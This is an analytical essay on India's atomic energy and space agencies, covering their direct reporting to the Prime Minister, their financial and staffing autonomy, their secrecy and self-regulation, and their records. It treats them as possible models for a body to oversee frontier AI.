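# India's atomic energy and space agencies as models for overseeing frontier AI

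## What are the two agencies, and why do they answer to the Prime Minister?

India's Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) and its space agency, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), run the country's nuclear and space programmes. The DAE, which dates from 1954, looks for uranium, makes reactor fuel, builds and operates nuclear power stations, reprocesses the spent fuel and does India's nuclear weapons work. The department's *About DAE* lists six research centres, five state-owned companies and eleven grant-aided institutes, among other bodies. ISRO, which dates from 1969, designs and launches rockets and satellites. It has been part of the Department of Space since 1972.

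Most Indian departments have their own minister, but the Prime Minister is the minister for both atomic energy and space, and the scientists who head these two departments report to the Prime Minister directly. The closest thing they have to a supervising ministry is the Prime Minister's Office (PMO), the staff who serve the head of government. They also have more freedom than other departments over money and staff, and outsiders see less of their work. Together, these arrangements can be called insulation, meaning the protection of an agency from ordinary political, administrative and public pressure.

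This old arrangement is relevant now because governments have to decide who should oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The decision is awkward for middle powers such as India, which have real diplomatic and technical weight but do not host the leading developers of frontier AI. An ordinary ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), currently handles India's AI policy, and the obvious domestic alternative is a body modelled on the nuclear or space agency.

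### How an ordinary ministry works

In a ministry such as civil aviation, the minister, who is a member of Parliament, sets policy and answers to Parliament for it. The secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, works under the minister and usually belongs to the Indian Administrative Service, a corps of generalists who move every few years between unrelated posts. In May 2025 the Department of Atomic Energy (2025) had to reissue the membership list of its governing commission, partly because the secretary for civil aviation had become the secretary for government expenditure, replacing an official who had moved to the Cabinet Secretariat. Officials who rotate like this rely on files, rules and consultation. The Transaction of Business Rules (Government of India, 1961) set out which matters a minister may settle alone and which need the agreement of another ministry or the Cabinet.

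The finance ministry helps control other ministries' spending both before and after Parliament votes on the budget. When a ministry wants a new scheme, which the Government of India's financial rules of 2024 define as a programme through which departments spend resources to deliver goods or services, its officials draft the scheme and its financial adviser reviews the costs. If the scheme is large, a committee under the expenditure secretary, a finance ministry official, appraises it. The minister then approves it, or the Cabinet does if the sum is big enough, and the cost goes into the annual budget, on which the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, votes. After the vote, under rules that the Public Accounts Committee has set out, a ministry needs the expenditure secretary's prior approval to move ten million rupees (one crore) or more into a budget line from elsewhere. It needs Parliament's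 prior approval to spend above fixed limits on a "new service".

Departments also face scrutiny from outside. Standing committees, which are cross-party groups of members of Parliament, examine each department's budget and question its officials about it. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), an auditor whose independence the Constitution protects, examines what departments spent and whether they got value for it. The CAG's reports go to Parliament, where the Public Accounts Committee selects some of them, questions the secretary of the department concerned and publishes recommendations. The government must reply to these but need not accept them. Under the Right to Information (RTI) Act of 2005, any citizen can demand government records. Officials have thirty days to answer and may refuse on listed grounds such as national security, in which case the applicant can appeal to an information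 commission.

Outside checks do reach the nuclear and space departments. The DAE sent its 2025 membership list to the CAG and to the audit office for scientific departments as a matter of routine. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sub-Optimum Utilization of the Capacities of GSAT-18 Satellite* (2025) criticized the Department of Space over a single communications satellite. The same week, the standing committee on science asked why the department had cut funding for an astronaut's trip to the International Space Station, according to The Week's *Parliamentary panel voices concern over budget cuts for NASA-ISRO mission to ISS* (2025). The mission had slipped into the next financial year. ISRO's *Functions of Department of Space* is online because the RTI Act requires public bodies to publish such information without being asked. The exceptions are in the arrangements between the departments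 and these outside checks, and they date from the first years of independence.

### The nuclear line, 1948 to 1958

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first Prime Minister, brought an Atomic Energy Bill before the Constituent Assembly in April 1948, eight months after independence. It would let the government control atomic minerals and research and keep the work secret. One member, S. V. Krishnamurthy Rao, objected that British law limited secrecy to defence work, while the Indian bill would also cover peaceful research. Nehru replied that he did not know how to tell the two apart. The bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1948.

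Homi Bhabha, a Cambridge-trained physicist who had founded the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay, proposed the structure in a note of 26 April 1948. The note is in MP-IDSA's *Nuclear History Project* (2014), an online archive at a New Delhi defence institute. Bhabha wanted a very small body with executive power that answered directly to the Prime Minister. S. S. Bhatnagar, the government's leading science administrator, wrote to Nehru in support a week later, and by 28 May he could tell Bhabha that the Cabinet had approved an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It started work that August with Bhabha, Bhatnagar and the physicist K. S. Krishnan as its three members. But it sat inside a Department of Scientific Research, so Bhabha did not yet have everything he had asked for.

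He got the direct line in 1954, when a presidential order moved all atomic energy business into a new department under the Prime Minister. The Department of Atomic Energy's *History* dates the order to 3 August, while the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's *Department of Atomic Energy* (1970) gives 2 August.

On 1 March 1958, the government passed a resolution to replace the old AEC with one that had "full executive and financial powers", more or less like the Railway Board, which ran the state railways. It reasoned that atomic energy was new, strategic and internationally delicate, and so needed an organisation "free from all non-essential restrictions or needlessly inelastic rules". The new AEC would frame the DAE's policy for the Prime Minister's approval, prepare the DAE's budget and carry out the government's decisions. Within the budget Parliament approved, it would have "the power of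 the Government of India, both administrative and financial". An ordinary department has to ask another part of the government to approve anything beyond its own powers, but the DAE could ask the AEC.

Under the resolution, the DAE's secretary was also the AEC's chairman, so one person ran the department, chaired the body that set its policy, and carried that body's recommendations to the Prime Minister. The chairman could also overrule every other member, except that a Member for Finance could insist that a financial disagreement go to the Prime Minister and the Finance Minister together.

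When the Estimates Committee took evidence in October 1969, its members could not see why India needed both a department and a commission covering the same ground. Vikram Sarabhai, who by then held both posts, answered that having one person in charge of the two bodies kept them from diverging. The government explained in a written note that the AEC could take no decision with which the chairman disagreed. The committee worried that members were unlikely to form independent opinions under such a rule. Sarabhai replied that no chairman had ever used the power to overrule, and that it was meant to fix responsibility, since a chief executive who had it could not later blame the board. This is a decent argument, but the unused veto does not show whether members were independent. They may always have reached agreement with the chairman, or they may have seen no point in starting an argument they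 would lose, especially as two of the four other members in 1969 had been appointed for one year on his recommendation.

Nehru's own reasons were more practical. On 24 March, he told the Lok Sabha (1958) that Bhabha was doing too much. Bhabha was secretary of the department, chairman of the AEC, director of the Tata Institute and director of the Atomic Energy Establishment at Trombay, near Bombay, which already had a staff of about 700. Nehru argued that only a scientist who knew the entire field could run Trombay, so somebody else had to take over the administration. A career civil servant would join the AEC as Member for Finance and Administration and do most of a secretary's office work, leaving important policy to Bhabha.

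Two and a half weeks later the department's budget came before the Lok Sabha (1958), and Nehru described himself as a layman who had to rely on his scientific colleagues. He defended the programme by saying that India was short of power. He recalled that some 80 per cent of the energy Indians used came from cow dung, and said coal and rivers would last perhaps thirty or forty years if Indians ever consumed energy at the American rate. He thought trained people were scarcer than money and that it was better to concentrate them in one establishment than to scatter them over the universities. The house had two hours for three budget demands worth nearly 79 million rupees, and members could expect about five minutes each. V. P. Nayar, the member for Quilon in Kerala, complained that nobody could do justice to the subject in that time. Because the minister deferred to his experts and members had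 so little time for debate, supervision was going to be light whatever the department's formal structure.

The AEC's membership has changed a good deal since. In the first ten years all three members were scientists. By 1969 there were five: Sarabhai, the head of the Trombay laboratory, the Prime Minister's secretary, a finance ministry secretary and the industrialist J. R. D. Tata. The May 2025 list has twelve. The DAE secretary is chairman, and the other members are the National Security Adviser, the Prime Minister's principal secretary, the cabinet secretary, the foreign secretary, the expenditure secretary, a Member for Finance, the director of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (the Trombay laboratory's name since 1967) and four senior figures from Indian science, two of them former chairmen. According to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Atomic Energy Commission*, the Prime Minister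 still approves the members each year on the chairman's recommendation. The officials who sit on the AEC because of another post are hardly beholden to the chairman, and some are among the most powerful people in Delhi. But they are all insiders, and no member represents Parliament, a state government or electricity consumers.

### The space line, 1962 to 1972

India's space programme began within its atomic energy programme. In 1962 the government set up the Indian National Committee for Space Research under the DAE. Its driving force was Sarabhai, a physicist who directed the Physical Research Laboratory in Ahmedabad. In 1963 his team fired a small research rocket from Thumba, on the Kerala coast. ISRO replaced the committee in August 1969 (ISRO, *Genesis*). For ten years, space scientists needed no separate grant of administrative freedom. Rajan (1987), an official at ISRO's headquarters,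 points out in *Management of the Indian Space Programme* that they could use the DAE's, and quotes the phrase "needlessly inelastic rules" from the 1958 resolution.

Sarabhai became chairman of the AEC in 1966, after Bhabha died in an air crash. In *Unfriendly guardians*, Ji (2021) found from the files of the Prime Minister's Secretariat (the PMO's forerunner) that Sarabhai was the favoured candidate from the start, and that the secretariat's rulings on who controlled what helped to protect him from challenge. This protection mattered because his views on the nuclear programme differed sharply from Bhabha's. But Ji also records that Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter and Prime Minister from January 1966, resisted Sarabhai's wish to raise space to the same rank as atomic energy. Parliament's Estimates Committee listed space research among activities only remotely connected with the AEC's field,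 and did not believe that one chairman and four part-time members could supervise them all.

Sarabhai died suddenly at the end of December 1971. Within days Indira Gandhi wrote to Satish Dhawan, an aeronautical engineer who directed the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and was then teaching in California. L. K. Jha, India's ambassador in Washington, passed on her message in a letter dated 7 January (Jha 1972). She told Dhawan that the country had invested too much in space to let the organisation crumble and that she meant to separate it from the AEC, adding, "It will be for you to structure this new organisation." Dhawan wanted to stay on as director of his institute. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *Indira Gandhi was skeptical on Satish Dhawan as head*, he also wanted her to set up space research along the same lines as atomic research, and she agreed after consulting two scientific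 advisers.

The government copied its atomic energy arrangements for space. The Government of India's *Establishment of Space Commission*, a resolution of 1 June 1972, created a commission to set policy, alongside a Department of Space under the Prime Minister. ISRO moved there from the Department of Atomic Energy that year, in September according to its official history and on 1 June according to its FAQ. When Indira Gandhi laid the resolution before the Lok Sabha (1972) in August, she was Prime Minister and also Minister of Space, Atomic Energy, Electronics, Home Affairs, and Information and Broadcasting. Reporting directly to the Prime Minister is valuable, but a Prime Minister with so many other duties may have little attention to give.

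Dhawan held one more post than Bhabha. He was secretary of the department, chairman of the Space Commission and chairman of ISRO, and his successor took over all three. Rajan explains that when one person makes the technical, managerial, administrative and policy decisions, fewer files have to wait for someone else. Rajan is sympathetic to Dhawan. He sent him the paper with a covering letter, and he admits that it may contain personal bias. He does report a drawback: quarrels between ISRO's centres tended to go all the way up to the chairman. He credits Dhawan's handling of large review meetings with keeping this under control. We can't tell from his evidence whether the design would work as well under a less skilful chairman.

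### How a reactor got its money

The nuclear power station at Kalpakkam, south of Madras, shows how the system worked in practice, because the Estimates Committee examined the project in detail while engineers were still building it.

The project began with a Central Electricity Authority forecast that Tamil Nadu would be short of more than 400 megawatts by 1970–71. In 1966–67 the DAE's engineers produced a project report with a capital cost of about 690 million rupees. The proposal then went to the AEC for a decision. The AEC's chairman had also overseen the department that wrote the proposal, and its Member for Finance had to agree to any spending beyond what the DAE could authorise by itself.

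The Member for Finance then took the department's annual budget request to the expenditure secretary, who compared the total with what the DAE had managed to spend before and suggested reductions. The two had to agree on a figure. The Planning Commission, which drew up India's five-year plans at the time, had its own say over the longer-term allocation. Once Parliament had voted the money, the AEC could sanction the project itself. As in any ministry, a few decisions still had to go to the minister, who was the Prime Minister, or to the Cabinet.

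A management board was responsible for building the station. It could decide any administrative, financial or technical matter as long as it stayed within the sanctioned cost, the foreign exchange allowance and the annual budget, and did not change the basic design or lower safety standards. Before the station could start up, the board needed clearance from the DAE that the nuclear hazards were under control.

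An irrigation dam or coal-fired power station proposed by an ordinary ministry starts out much as a reactor does, with a forecast, a report and a budget line, but the individual project is examined by different people. Finance ministry officials with no stake in the dam appraise it on its merits, and the ministry goes back to them if it later wants to do something beyond its delegated powers. For the reactor, the finance ministry negotiated the department's total budget, then left the projects to one official who sat on the AEC. Sarabhai told the committee that this was the purpose of the arrangement, since the AEC could do things for which other departments "would have to go up to higher levels".

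The government argued that the Member for Finance attended all the AEC's deliberations and so understood the programme far better than the expenditure secretary could understand any ordinary ministry. It also said he was independent because his main job was elsewhere. I. G. Patel, a finance ministry secretary who held the post in 1969, assured the committee that the extra work was not "unduly heavy". But the committee thought a department with a budget of some 930 million rupees a year needed a full-time Member for Finance, and it asked for one.

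The Kalpakkam project moved slowly even though the DAE was free from clearances. Between 1965 and September 1969, the budgets set aside 114 million rupees for it, and the DAE spent 36 million. France had not provided the credit that the DAE expected, Indian consultants were new to the work, and Canadian nickel workers had gone on strike. The department's list of causes included procedural delays in placing orders against foreign credits. So an agency that doesn't have to wait for its own finance ministry can still be delayed by others, such as foreign lenders and suppliers.

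Rocket projects go through the Space Commission in the same way. Rajan describes a ten-year plan, a departmental budget that ISRO has partly rebuilt from zero each year since 1977, and a lead centre for each project with financial powers delegated by the department. India's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, became a project in 1973 at the Vikram Sarabhai Space Centre near Trivandrum. About 440 industrial suppliers contributed to it, and in July 1980 it put a satellite into orbit.

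### A junior minister asks questions, 1967

Only one person is known to have tried to add an ordinary layer of ministerial supervision to the nuclear arrangement, and his attempt ended after a brief exchange of letters. The historian Ramachandra Guha tells the story in *Our Atom State*, a 2009 newspaper essay based on correspondence he found by chance and photocopied.

After the 1967 election, Indira Gandhi appointed M. S. Gurupadaswamy as Minister of State for Atomic Energy, a junior post under her. He toured the plants, talked to scientists and staff, and wrote to her that work at the AEC was low-key, delays were serious and morale had suffered. He proposed procedures to hold the programme accountable for its schedules, output, costs and technical performance. He then asked Sarabhai for project costs, recent spending with the foreign exchange share, and the reasons for delay. He considered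 using this information to compare the AEC with the boards that ran the railways and the postal service.

Sarabhai went over Gurupadaswamy's head and wrote to the Prime Minister. He said that nothing in the AEC's constitution provided for a minister of state to concern himself with policy or with carrying it out, and that it would be "most unfortunate" if demands for information at this level and frequency altered the relations between the AEC, its chairman and the Prime Minister. He was right about the text of the 1958 resolution, which makes the chairman responsible under the Prime Minister and sends the AEC's policy recommendations to the Prime Minister through the chairman. His position was weaker on substance, because the same resolution names the Railway Board as the AEC's model, and Gurupadaswamy had used the Railway Board as one of his two comparisons.

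Indira Gandhi sent the letters to her secretary with a handwritten comment: "Shri Gurupadaswamy is full of zeal. Dr Sarabhai thinks it is misplaced zeal!" The chairman kept his direct access to the Prime Minister. Later Prime Ministers have continued to appoint ministers of state for atomic energy and for space, who speak for the departments in Parliament, but the departments' secretaries still report to the Prime Minister. In 2009, Guha called for someone to finally take up Gurupadaswamy's demand.

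Guha is a severe critic of the nuclear programme, and he had only fragments of the correspondence. He also overstates the case when he writes that an act of Parliament put the AEC beyond Parliament's scrutiny. Two years after the exchange of letters, the Estimates Committee questioned Sarabhai and obtained much the same kind of information that Gurupadaswamy had wanted, including the unspent budgets at Kalpakkam. But the committee had no power to make the government act. In 1970 it asked for a full-time Member for Finance for the AEC. In May 2025 the Space Commission's Member for Finance was covering the AEC's finances as an additional duty until the government could find a regular appointee.

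### The five features of insulation

The nuclear and space agencies' autonomy has at least five parts, and a government could copy some of them without the rest.

Both agencies report directly to the Prime Minister, which is their best-known feature. The Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) has done so since 1954 and the Department of Space since 1972. The secretary of each department also chairs the commission that sets its policy, so there is no separate board between the secretary and the Prime Minister.

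Both also control spending, within the limits Parliament votes. The AEC exercises the government's financial powers, with its Member for Finance as the check. The Department of Space's *Book of Financial Powers* (2016) is based on an article of the Space Commission's founding resolution and sets out who in the department may spend what.

Control of staff is less well known but may matter just as much to the people who work there. In April 1958 the deputy defence minister told the Lok Sabha that senior posts in the ordnance factories were filled through the Union Public Service Commission, the national recruiting body. On the same day Nehru described how the DAE filled its new training school. The department had interviewed over 1,100 of more than 7,000 applicants and picked about 200. The DAE told the Estimates Committee that it had special powers over appointments. Space scientists can be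 promoted on merit even when no post is vacant, under a scheme derived from the DAE's, and the *DOS Employees' (CCA) Rules, 1976* give the Department of Space its own disciplinary code. Rajan notes, though, that ISRO lost some of its procedural flexibility in 1975, when it became a full government body.

The two agencies have different legal grounds for secrecy. The DAE has had a statute to rely on since 1948. The Government of India's *Atomic Energy Act, 1962* has a section restricting the disclosure of information, and the SHANTI Act, which replaced it in December 2025, also has a secrecy clause. In April 1970 a member of Parliament complained in the Lok Sabha (1970) that the government was refusing members atomic energy information that foreign countries already had, and quoted the Prime Minister as saying that she did not want to give it an official seal. The space agency was created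 by a resolution rather than an act of Parliament, so it has had to rely on the general law, including the RTI Act's exemptions for security and for the state's scientific interests. An agency can also have legal protection for secrecy without answering to the Prime Minister. India's defence research organisation works under an ordinary minister, yet it is on the RTI Act's list of exempt security bodies, while the DAE and the Department of Space are not.

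Self-regulation, the fifth feature, means that an agency judges its own safety and its own mistakes. Under the arrangements that the Estimates Committee described in 1970, the department building the Kalpakkam reactor would also clear it as safe. In 1983 the government set up a separate Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, but it did so by executive order, and the board answered to the AEC. ISRO has essentially no outside regulator for its launches. When one of its rockets fails, ISRO forms the Failure Analysis Committee that investigates the cause.

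## Why would insulation be expected to help, or to harm?

Political scientists have argued for decades about how much freedom an agency should have, mostly with countries other than India in mind. Those who favour insulation worry about politicians who use agencies to reward their supporters, and about rules that stop competent officials from acting sensibly. Those who distrust it worry mainly about information, because outsiders often don't understand an agency they can't interfere with.

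### Patronage and red tape

Barbara Geddes, an American political scientist, studied patronage in Latin America. A professional civil service is good for a country in the long run, but a president who fills government offices with supporters is more likely to stay in power. Geddes called this the politician's dilemma, also the title of her 1994 book. According to Wikisum's *Geddes*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book, she expected legislators to vote for reform only when the two largest parties had about the same amount of patronage to lose and the legislators had some additional reason to act, such as pressure from voters.

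Those conditions are rare, and some Brazilian presidents worked around the ministries instead of reforming them. Juscelino Kubitschek, who took office in 1956, announced a Target Plan with about thirty goals in areas such as electricity, transport, steel and cars. He left some goals to the ordinary ministries and gave others to protected bodies, including executive groups that reported directly to him. Geddes compares the two in *Insulation and the Struggle for Reform in Brazil, 1930-1964* and finds that, on average, the insulated agencies met their targets in full, while the ordinary ones achieved about a third of theirs.

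That gap is too wide to dismiss, but Kubitschek did not assign the goals at random. He could give the protected agencies the goals he cared about most and the money for them. Some goals were also easier than others. Foreign carmakers could gain a protected market by building factories in Brazil, whereas a bigger wheat harvest required good weather and the cooperation of thousands of farmers.

Her argument also fits India less well than Brazil. India already chose its senior civil servants by competitive examination, and in the 1958 resolution on atomic energy the government complained about inflexible rules, not patronage. If insulation helped the Indian agencies, it probably did so by freeing skilled people from procedures suited to other kinds of work.

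In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) defines an agency as more autonomous when politicians give it fewer and more general instructions. He expects the quality of government to rise with autonomy up to a point and then fall. With very little autonomy, officials can do nothing that a detailed rule does not cover, so they are slow and indecisive. With too much, the agency chooses its own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy before the two world wars.

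The best level of autonomy depends on what Fukuyama calls capacity, which is an agency's resources and the professionalism of its staff. Incompetent or corrupt officials need tight rules, while well-trained ones do better with room to experiment. He found India hard to place because it had both widespread corruption and too much red tape. He thought the agency that auctioned radio spectrum needed stricter rules after a recent scandal, and that Hyderabad's water authority needed relief from conflicting political demands.

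On this reasoning, the DAE and ISRO should have a good deal of freedom, because they recruit highly trained people. But Fukuyama based his curve on argument and examples, and gave no way to locate the peak for a particular agency. This makes the theory rather easy to defend, because its supporters can say that an agency that does well was near the peak and that one that does badly had too much or too little freedom.

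Katherine Bersch and Fukuyama later tested the idea in *Calibrating autonomy*, using a survey of more than 3,200 Brazilian federal officials. They distinguished independence, which is freedom from elected politicians and their appointees, from discretion, which is freedom from laws, rules and protocols. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that officials' ratings of their agency's work rose steadily with how independent they thought it was. Ratings were highest at a middle level of discretion and lower when there was more or less of it.

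The same officials supplied both ratings, so those who were happy at work may have rated both generously. They were also judging their own agencies, which gives outsiders reason to doubt the ratings. *Does quantity mean quality?*, which also used a survey of over 3,200 people in Brazil, did not support the common claim that autonomous regulatory agencies have more capacity and perform better than other agencies.

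Still, the distinction between independence and discretion is useful for India. The two agencies' powers over money and staff give them plenty of discretion, but they answer to the prime minister, the country's most powerful politician, and are independent only of other politicians. American writers usually mean something quite different by an insulated agency. In *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, for example, it is an agency that the president cannot easily control. Findings about such agencies apply only partly to India, where the design depends on the head of government being willing to supervise.

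### What a minister can know

A head of government who supervises scientists faces what social scientists call the principal-agent problem. The principal (the head of government) has to rely on agents (the scientists) who know more about the work and may want something slightly different.

Suppose a Prime Minister wants a reactor that is safe, cheap and finished on time. The engineers want that too, but they also want to keep their programme alive and perhaps try an interesting design. They estimate how long the work will take and what it will cost, and if it runs late, they give an explanation that may be true. The Prime Minister cannot tell whether bad luck or bad management caused the delay without asking someone who understands reactors, and most such people work for the department. Nehru, a layman by his own account, was in this position.

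The difficulty is much smaller when everyone can see the result. A rocket either puts its satellite into orbit or does not, and foreign governments can track the satellite. A Prime Minister who knows nothing about rocketry can let the engineers work as they like and judge them by the launch. Safety is harder to judge. A reactor with a faulty emergency cooling system can produce electricity normally for years, and only the people who inspect the system know about the fault. If their superiors don't want to hear about it, the minister probably won't find out.

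Visible results can mislead too. *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, a study of foreign aid agencies, argues that managers who must show measurable success to legislators and boards will control their field staff to produce measurable results, even where the staff's judgement would lead to better projects. A space agency could favour launches, which are easy to count, over the less visible work of making sure the satellites are used.

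Fukuyama accepts that outsiders find it hard to judge professionals, but he is more hopeful. Doctors and engineers largely regulate themselves because their training gives them norms as well as skills, and relying on norms takes much less effort than watching people. He also thinks the principal-agent model leaves out the way authority in a good bureaucracy often runs upward, from the expert to the politician. That describes Bhabha and Nehru rather well, since Nehru could hardly have set goals for a nuclear programme that only Bhabha knew how to design.

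But professional norms can have this effect only if engineers are free to act on them. An engineer who thinks a valve is unsafe may have to choose between professional standards and an employer's wishes, and if one department runs nearly all the country's reactors, the engineer has nowhere else to use the same skills.

Another possible answer is to check the agency afterwards. *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy* notes that some democracies other than the United States use stronger review after a decision in place of strict procedures before it. The resolutions that created India's nuclear and space commissions removed many of the prior checks. Removing them is reasonable if the later checks are strong enough to make up for it, which depends on whether auditors, regulators and members of Parliament can find out what happened.

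### Autonomy that an agency has to earn

In the arguments so far, politicians give agencies their freedom. The American political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks agencies can win it for themselves. In *The forging of bureaucratic autonomy* (2001), he examines why the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture came to make new policies of their own in the decades around 1900, while the Interior Department did not.

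His answer is reputation. Middle-ranking officials in the successful departments developed services that nobody else could provide, and built support for them among groups as different as farmers, businesses, reformers, scientists and newspapers. Once enough of these groups trusted an agency, politicians who opposed its plans risked offending them all. Congress still made the laws, but often passed ones that officials had proposed. The Post Office, for instance, expanded into parcel delivery and savings accounts.

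Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs, held by many audiences, about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. Because these beliefs can be wrong, an agency that controls most of the information about itself can have a better reputation than it deserves, at least until an accident or a scandal.

Unlike Carpenter's departments, the AEC got its autonomy before it had earned a reputation, since Bhabha had the Cabinet's approval before there was much of a programme. He needed to convince only Nehru, who already trusted him. ISRO is closer to Carpenter's departments, because Indira Gandhi gave space its own department after a decade of research, although she too seems to have acted mainly on her regard for particular scientists. An agency that relies on one patron has less reason to please anyone else.

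Peter Evans, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, put this concern at the centre of his theory. In his 1995 book *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans looks at how Brazil, India and South Korea tried to build computer industries, and asks why some states help their economies to develop while others prey on them. He argues that a state needs a bureaucracy that recruits on merit and has a strong sense of common purpose, because otherwise companies capture the officials. The officials also need regular, organised contact with the businesses they hope to influence, so that they know what companies can do and whether their own plans are working.

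Evans originally meant ties to industry but later widened the idea to include other social groups, as *The evolution of thinking about the State in Peter Evans's view* explains. The wider version matters for nuclear power, where the relevant outsiders include people who live near the plant.

Brazil gives Evans's theory some support and complicates Geddes's comparison. *Burocracia e Políticas Públicas no Brasil*, a Portuguese-language volume on bureaucracy and public policy, draws on Celso Lafer's work to describe Kubitschek's protected agencies as highly insulated from politics but in close contact with business. The agencies had both of the qualities Evans asks for, so Geddes's figures cannot show whether they succeeded because politicians left them alone or because they knew their industries well.

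### A group apart

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Itty Abraham introduced the term "strategic enclave" for the laboratories and production facilities in atomic energy, space and defence research where civilian scientists develop India's most advanced military technology. He distinguished this enclave from the armed forces and from the older state factories that made conventional weapons. It had its own institutions and a close relationship with the country's political leaders.

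Some senior scientists moved between defence research and the atomic energy and space agencies. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam led ISRO's SLV-3 launcher project, moved to the defence research organisation in 1982 to run its missile programme, and later became President of India. Raja Ramanna, a nuclear physicist who helped lead India's first nuclear test in 1974, headed defence research for a few years and then became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

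Belonging to Abraham's enclave does not prove bad judgement. People who move between laboratories take knowledge with them, which is one reason India could build rockets and missiles with so few experts. But the enclave makes the principal-agent problem worse. A minister who cannot judge an expert would normally ask a second one. If the second expert trained in the same laboratories and hopes to work there again, the minister may get the same opinion from both.

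### Five predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that the Indian record could contradict.

1. Freedom over money and staff helps skilled people to finish difficult technical projects. If the nuclear and space agencies are as slow and as far over budget as ordinary state bodies doing comparable work, this is wrong.
2. Insulation helps where outsiders can see success for themselves, and harms where only the agency can see failure. Launches should therefore go better than reactor safety or the control of radiation. Frank public reporting of hidden faults by the agencies themselves would count against this.
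3. An agency that depends on outside users does better than one that depends only on the Prime Minister, because users complain when a service is poor. It fails if ISRO's relations with the users of its satellites made little difference to its work.
4. Inspectors and investigators who depend on an agency for their jobs, budgets or expertise seldom overrule it on anything costly. Repeated cases in which they did so, and the agency gave way, would be strong evidence against this.
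5. Insulation outlasts the reasons for it. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* found that insulated American agencies last significantly longer than others, and if India is similar, the DAE and the Department of Space will keep their privileges whether or not they perform. The prediction is wrong if governments have regularly cut back those privileges after poor results.

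The second and fourth predictions can conflict with the first. A department that builds reactors faster because nobody can stop it may also be accumulating undetected faults, and a count of finished reactors would measure only its speed.

### What two agencies can prove

India has no ordinary ministry that runs reactors or launches satellites, so we cannot tell how well one would have done. Besides insulation, the DAE and ISRO had gifted founders, great prestige, the attention of Prime Ministers and very many applicants to choose from, any of which might explain a success. They are also famous partly because of their achievements, and a study that starts with celebrated agencies will tend to make whatever they have in common look good.

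Leonard (2008), in *Where are 'pockets' of effective agencies likely in weak governance states*, reviewed the research on unusually good agencies in badly governed countries. He found a long list of hypotheses, mostly from case studies, and warned that such agencies may be exceptions to the normal pattern. One way to improve on this evidence is to study failures alongside successes. The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell did this in Ghana by comparing high-performing parts of the state with poorly performing ones, according to the Kellogg Institute, where she is a fellow.

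The Indian agencies offer some comparisons that could help separate the effects of different features of insulation. The two are insulated in much the same way, except that atomic energy has its own secrecy law and its failures are harder to see. If the agencies behave differently, those features are plausible causes, but so is the difference between reactors and rockets. The rules also changed with the creation of the nuclear regulator in 1983, the RTI Act in 2005 and the SHANTI Act in 2025, while the reporting line stayed the same. Comparing the years before and after each change can show whether one feature matters without the others.

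Two cases are enough to refute a sweeping claim, since even one insulated agency that regularly published its own mistakes would disprove the idea that insulation always leads to concealment. Some questions don't depend on the number of cases. For example, a single file could establish that an inspector's warning sat unanswered in a chairman's office for a year.

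## What have the agencies achieved, and what does insulation explain?

ISRO has launched satellites on its own rockets since 1980 and has put spacecraft into orbit around the Moon and Mars. The DAE designs and builds its own reactors and makes their fuel, but it has produced only a small part of the electricity it promised. The two agencies are insulated in similar ways, so the features they share can't explain why ISRO came much closer to its goals than the DAE did, though those features may explain what both did well or badly.

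### ISRO's rockets and probes

ISRO's SLV-3 rocket failed to reach orbit on its first flight, in August 1979, but succeeded eleven months later, making India the sixth country able to launch satellites (Bharadwaj 2026, *The PSLV Setback*). ISRO's next rocket, the ASLV, failed on its first two flights. ISRO flew it only twice more, then moved on to the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), which became its standard rocket.

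| Rocket | First flight | Record |
|---|---|---|
| SLV-3 | 1979 | Four flights to 1983; the first did not reach orbit |
| ASLV | 1987 | Four flights to 1994; the first two failed |
| PSLV | 1993 | 64 flights to January 2026: 59 successes, one partial success, four failures |
| GSLV | 2001 | 19 flights to September 2026; satellites lost in 2006, twice in 2010 and in 2021 |
| LVM3 | 2014 | No failures up to January 2026 |
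| SSLV | 2022 | Three flights to August 2024; the first failed |

The PSLV has a respectable success rate of 92 per cent, even counting the consecutive failures in May 2025 and January 2026 that have kept it grounded. Hindustan Times' *India eyes early-2027 launch of PSLV workhorse rocket after two failures* (2026) reports that India aims to resume launches in early 2027. Foreign customers have used the rocket to launch more than 400 satellites from 34 countries. A launch is cheap at 21 to 31 million dollars, although Bharadwaj puts the price per kilogram at more than twice that of SpaceX's Falcon 9.

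ISRO's probes have been cheap as well. Chandrayaan-1, which went into orbit around the Moon in 2008, cost about 3.9 billion rupees. The Mars Orbiter Mission of 2013 cost 4.5 billion rupees, or about 74 million dollars, and reached Mars on India's first attempt. NASA's Mars orbiter MAVEN, launched the same month, cost roughly nine times as much. The comparison overstates ISRO's cost advantage, because MAVEN carried several times the weight of instruments and American engineers earn far more. Chandrayaan-2 cost about 9.8 billion rupees, and its lander crashed on the Moon in September 2019. Chandrayaan-3 cost a little over 6 billion rupees and in August 2023 made the first soft landing near the Moon's south polar region, according to a minister's reply that Aviation Defence Universe reprinted.

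Foreign sanctions were the hardest test of ISRO's engineering. To lift heavy communications satellites, ISRO needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen at very low temperatures. In 1991 it agreed to buy such engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States argued that the deal would spread missile technology, and in 1992 it put sanctions on both organisations. Russia then agreed to supply finished engines without the technology. ISRO began its own engine project in 1994, lost the first engine in flight in April 2010 and reached orbit with the design in January 2014, twenty years after the project began.

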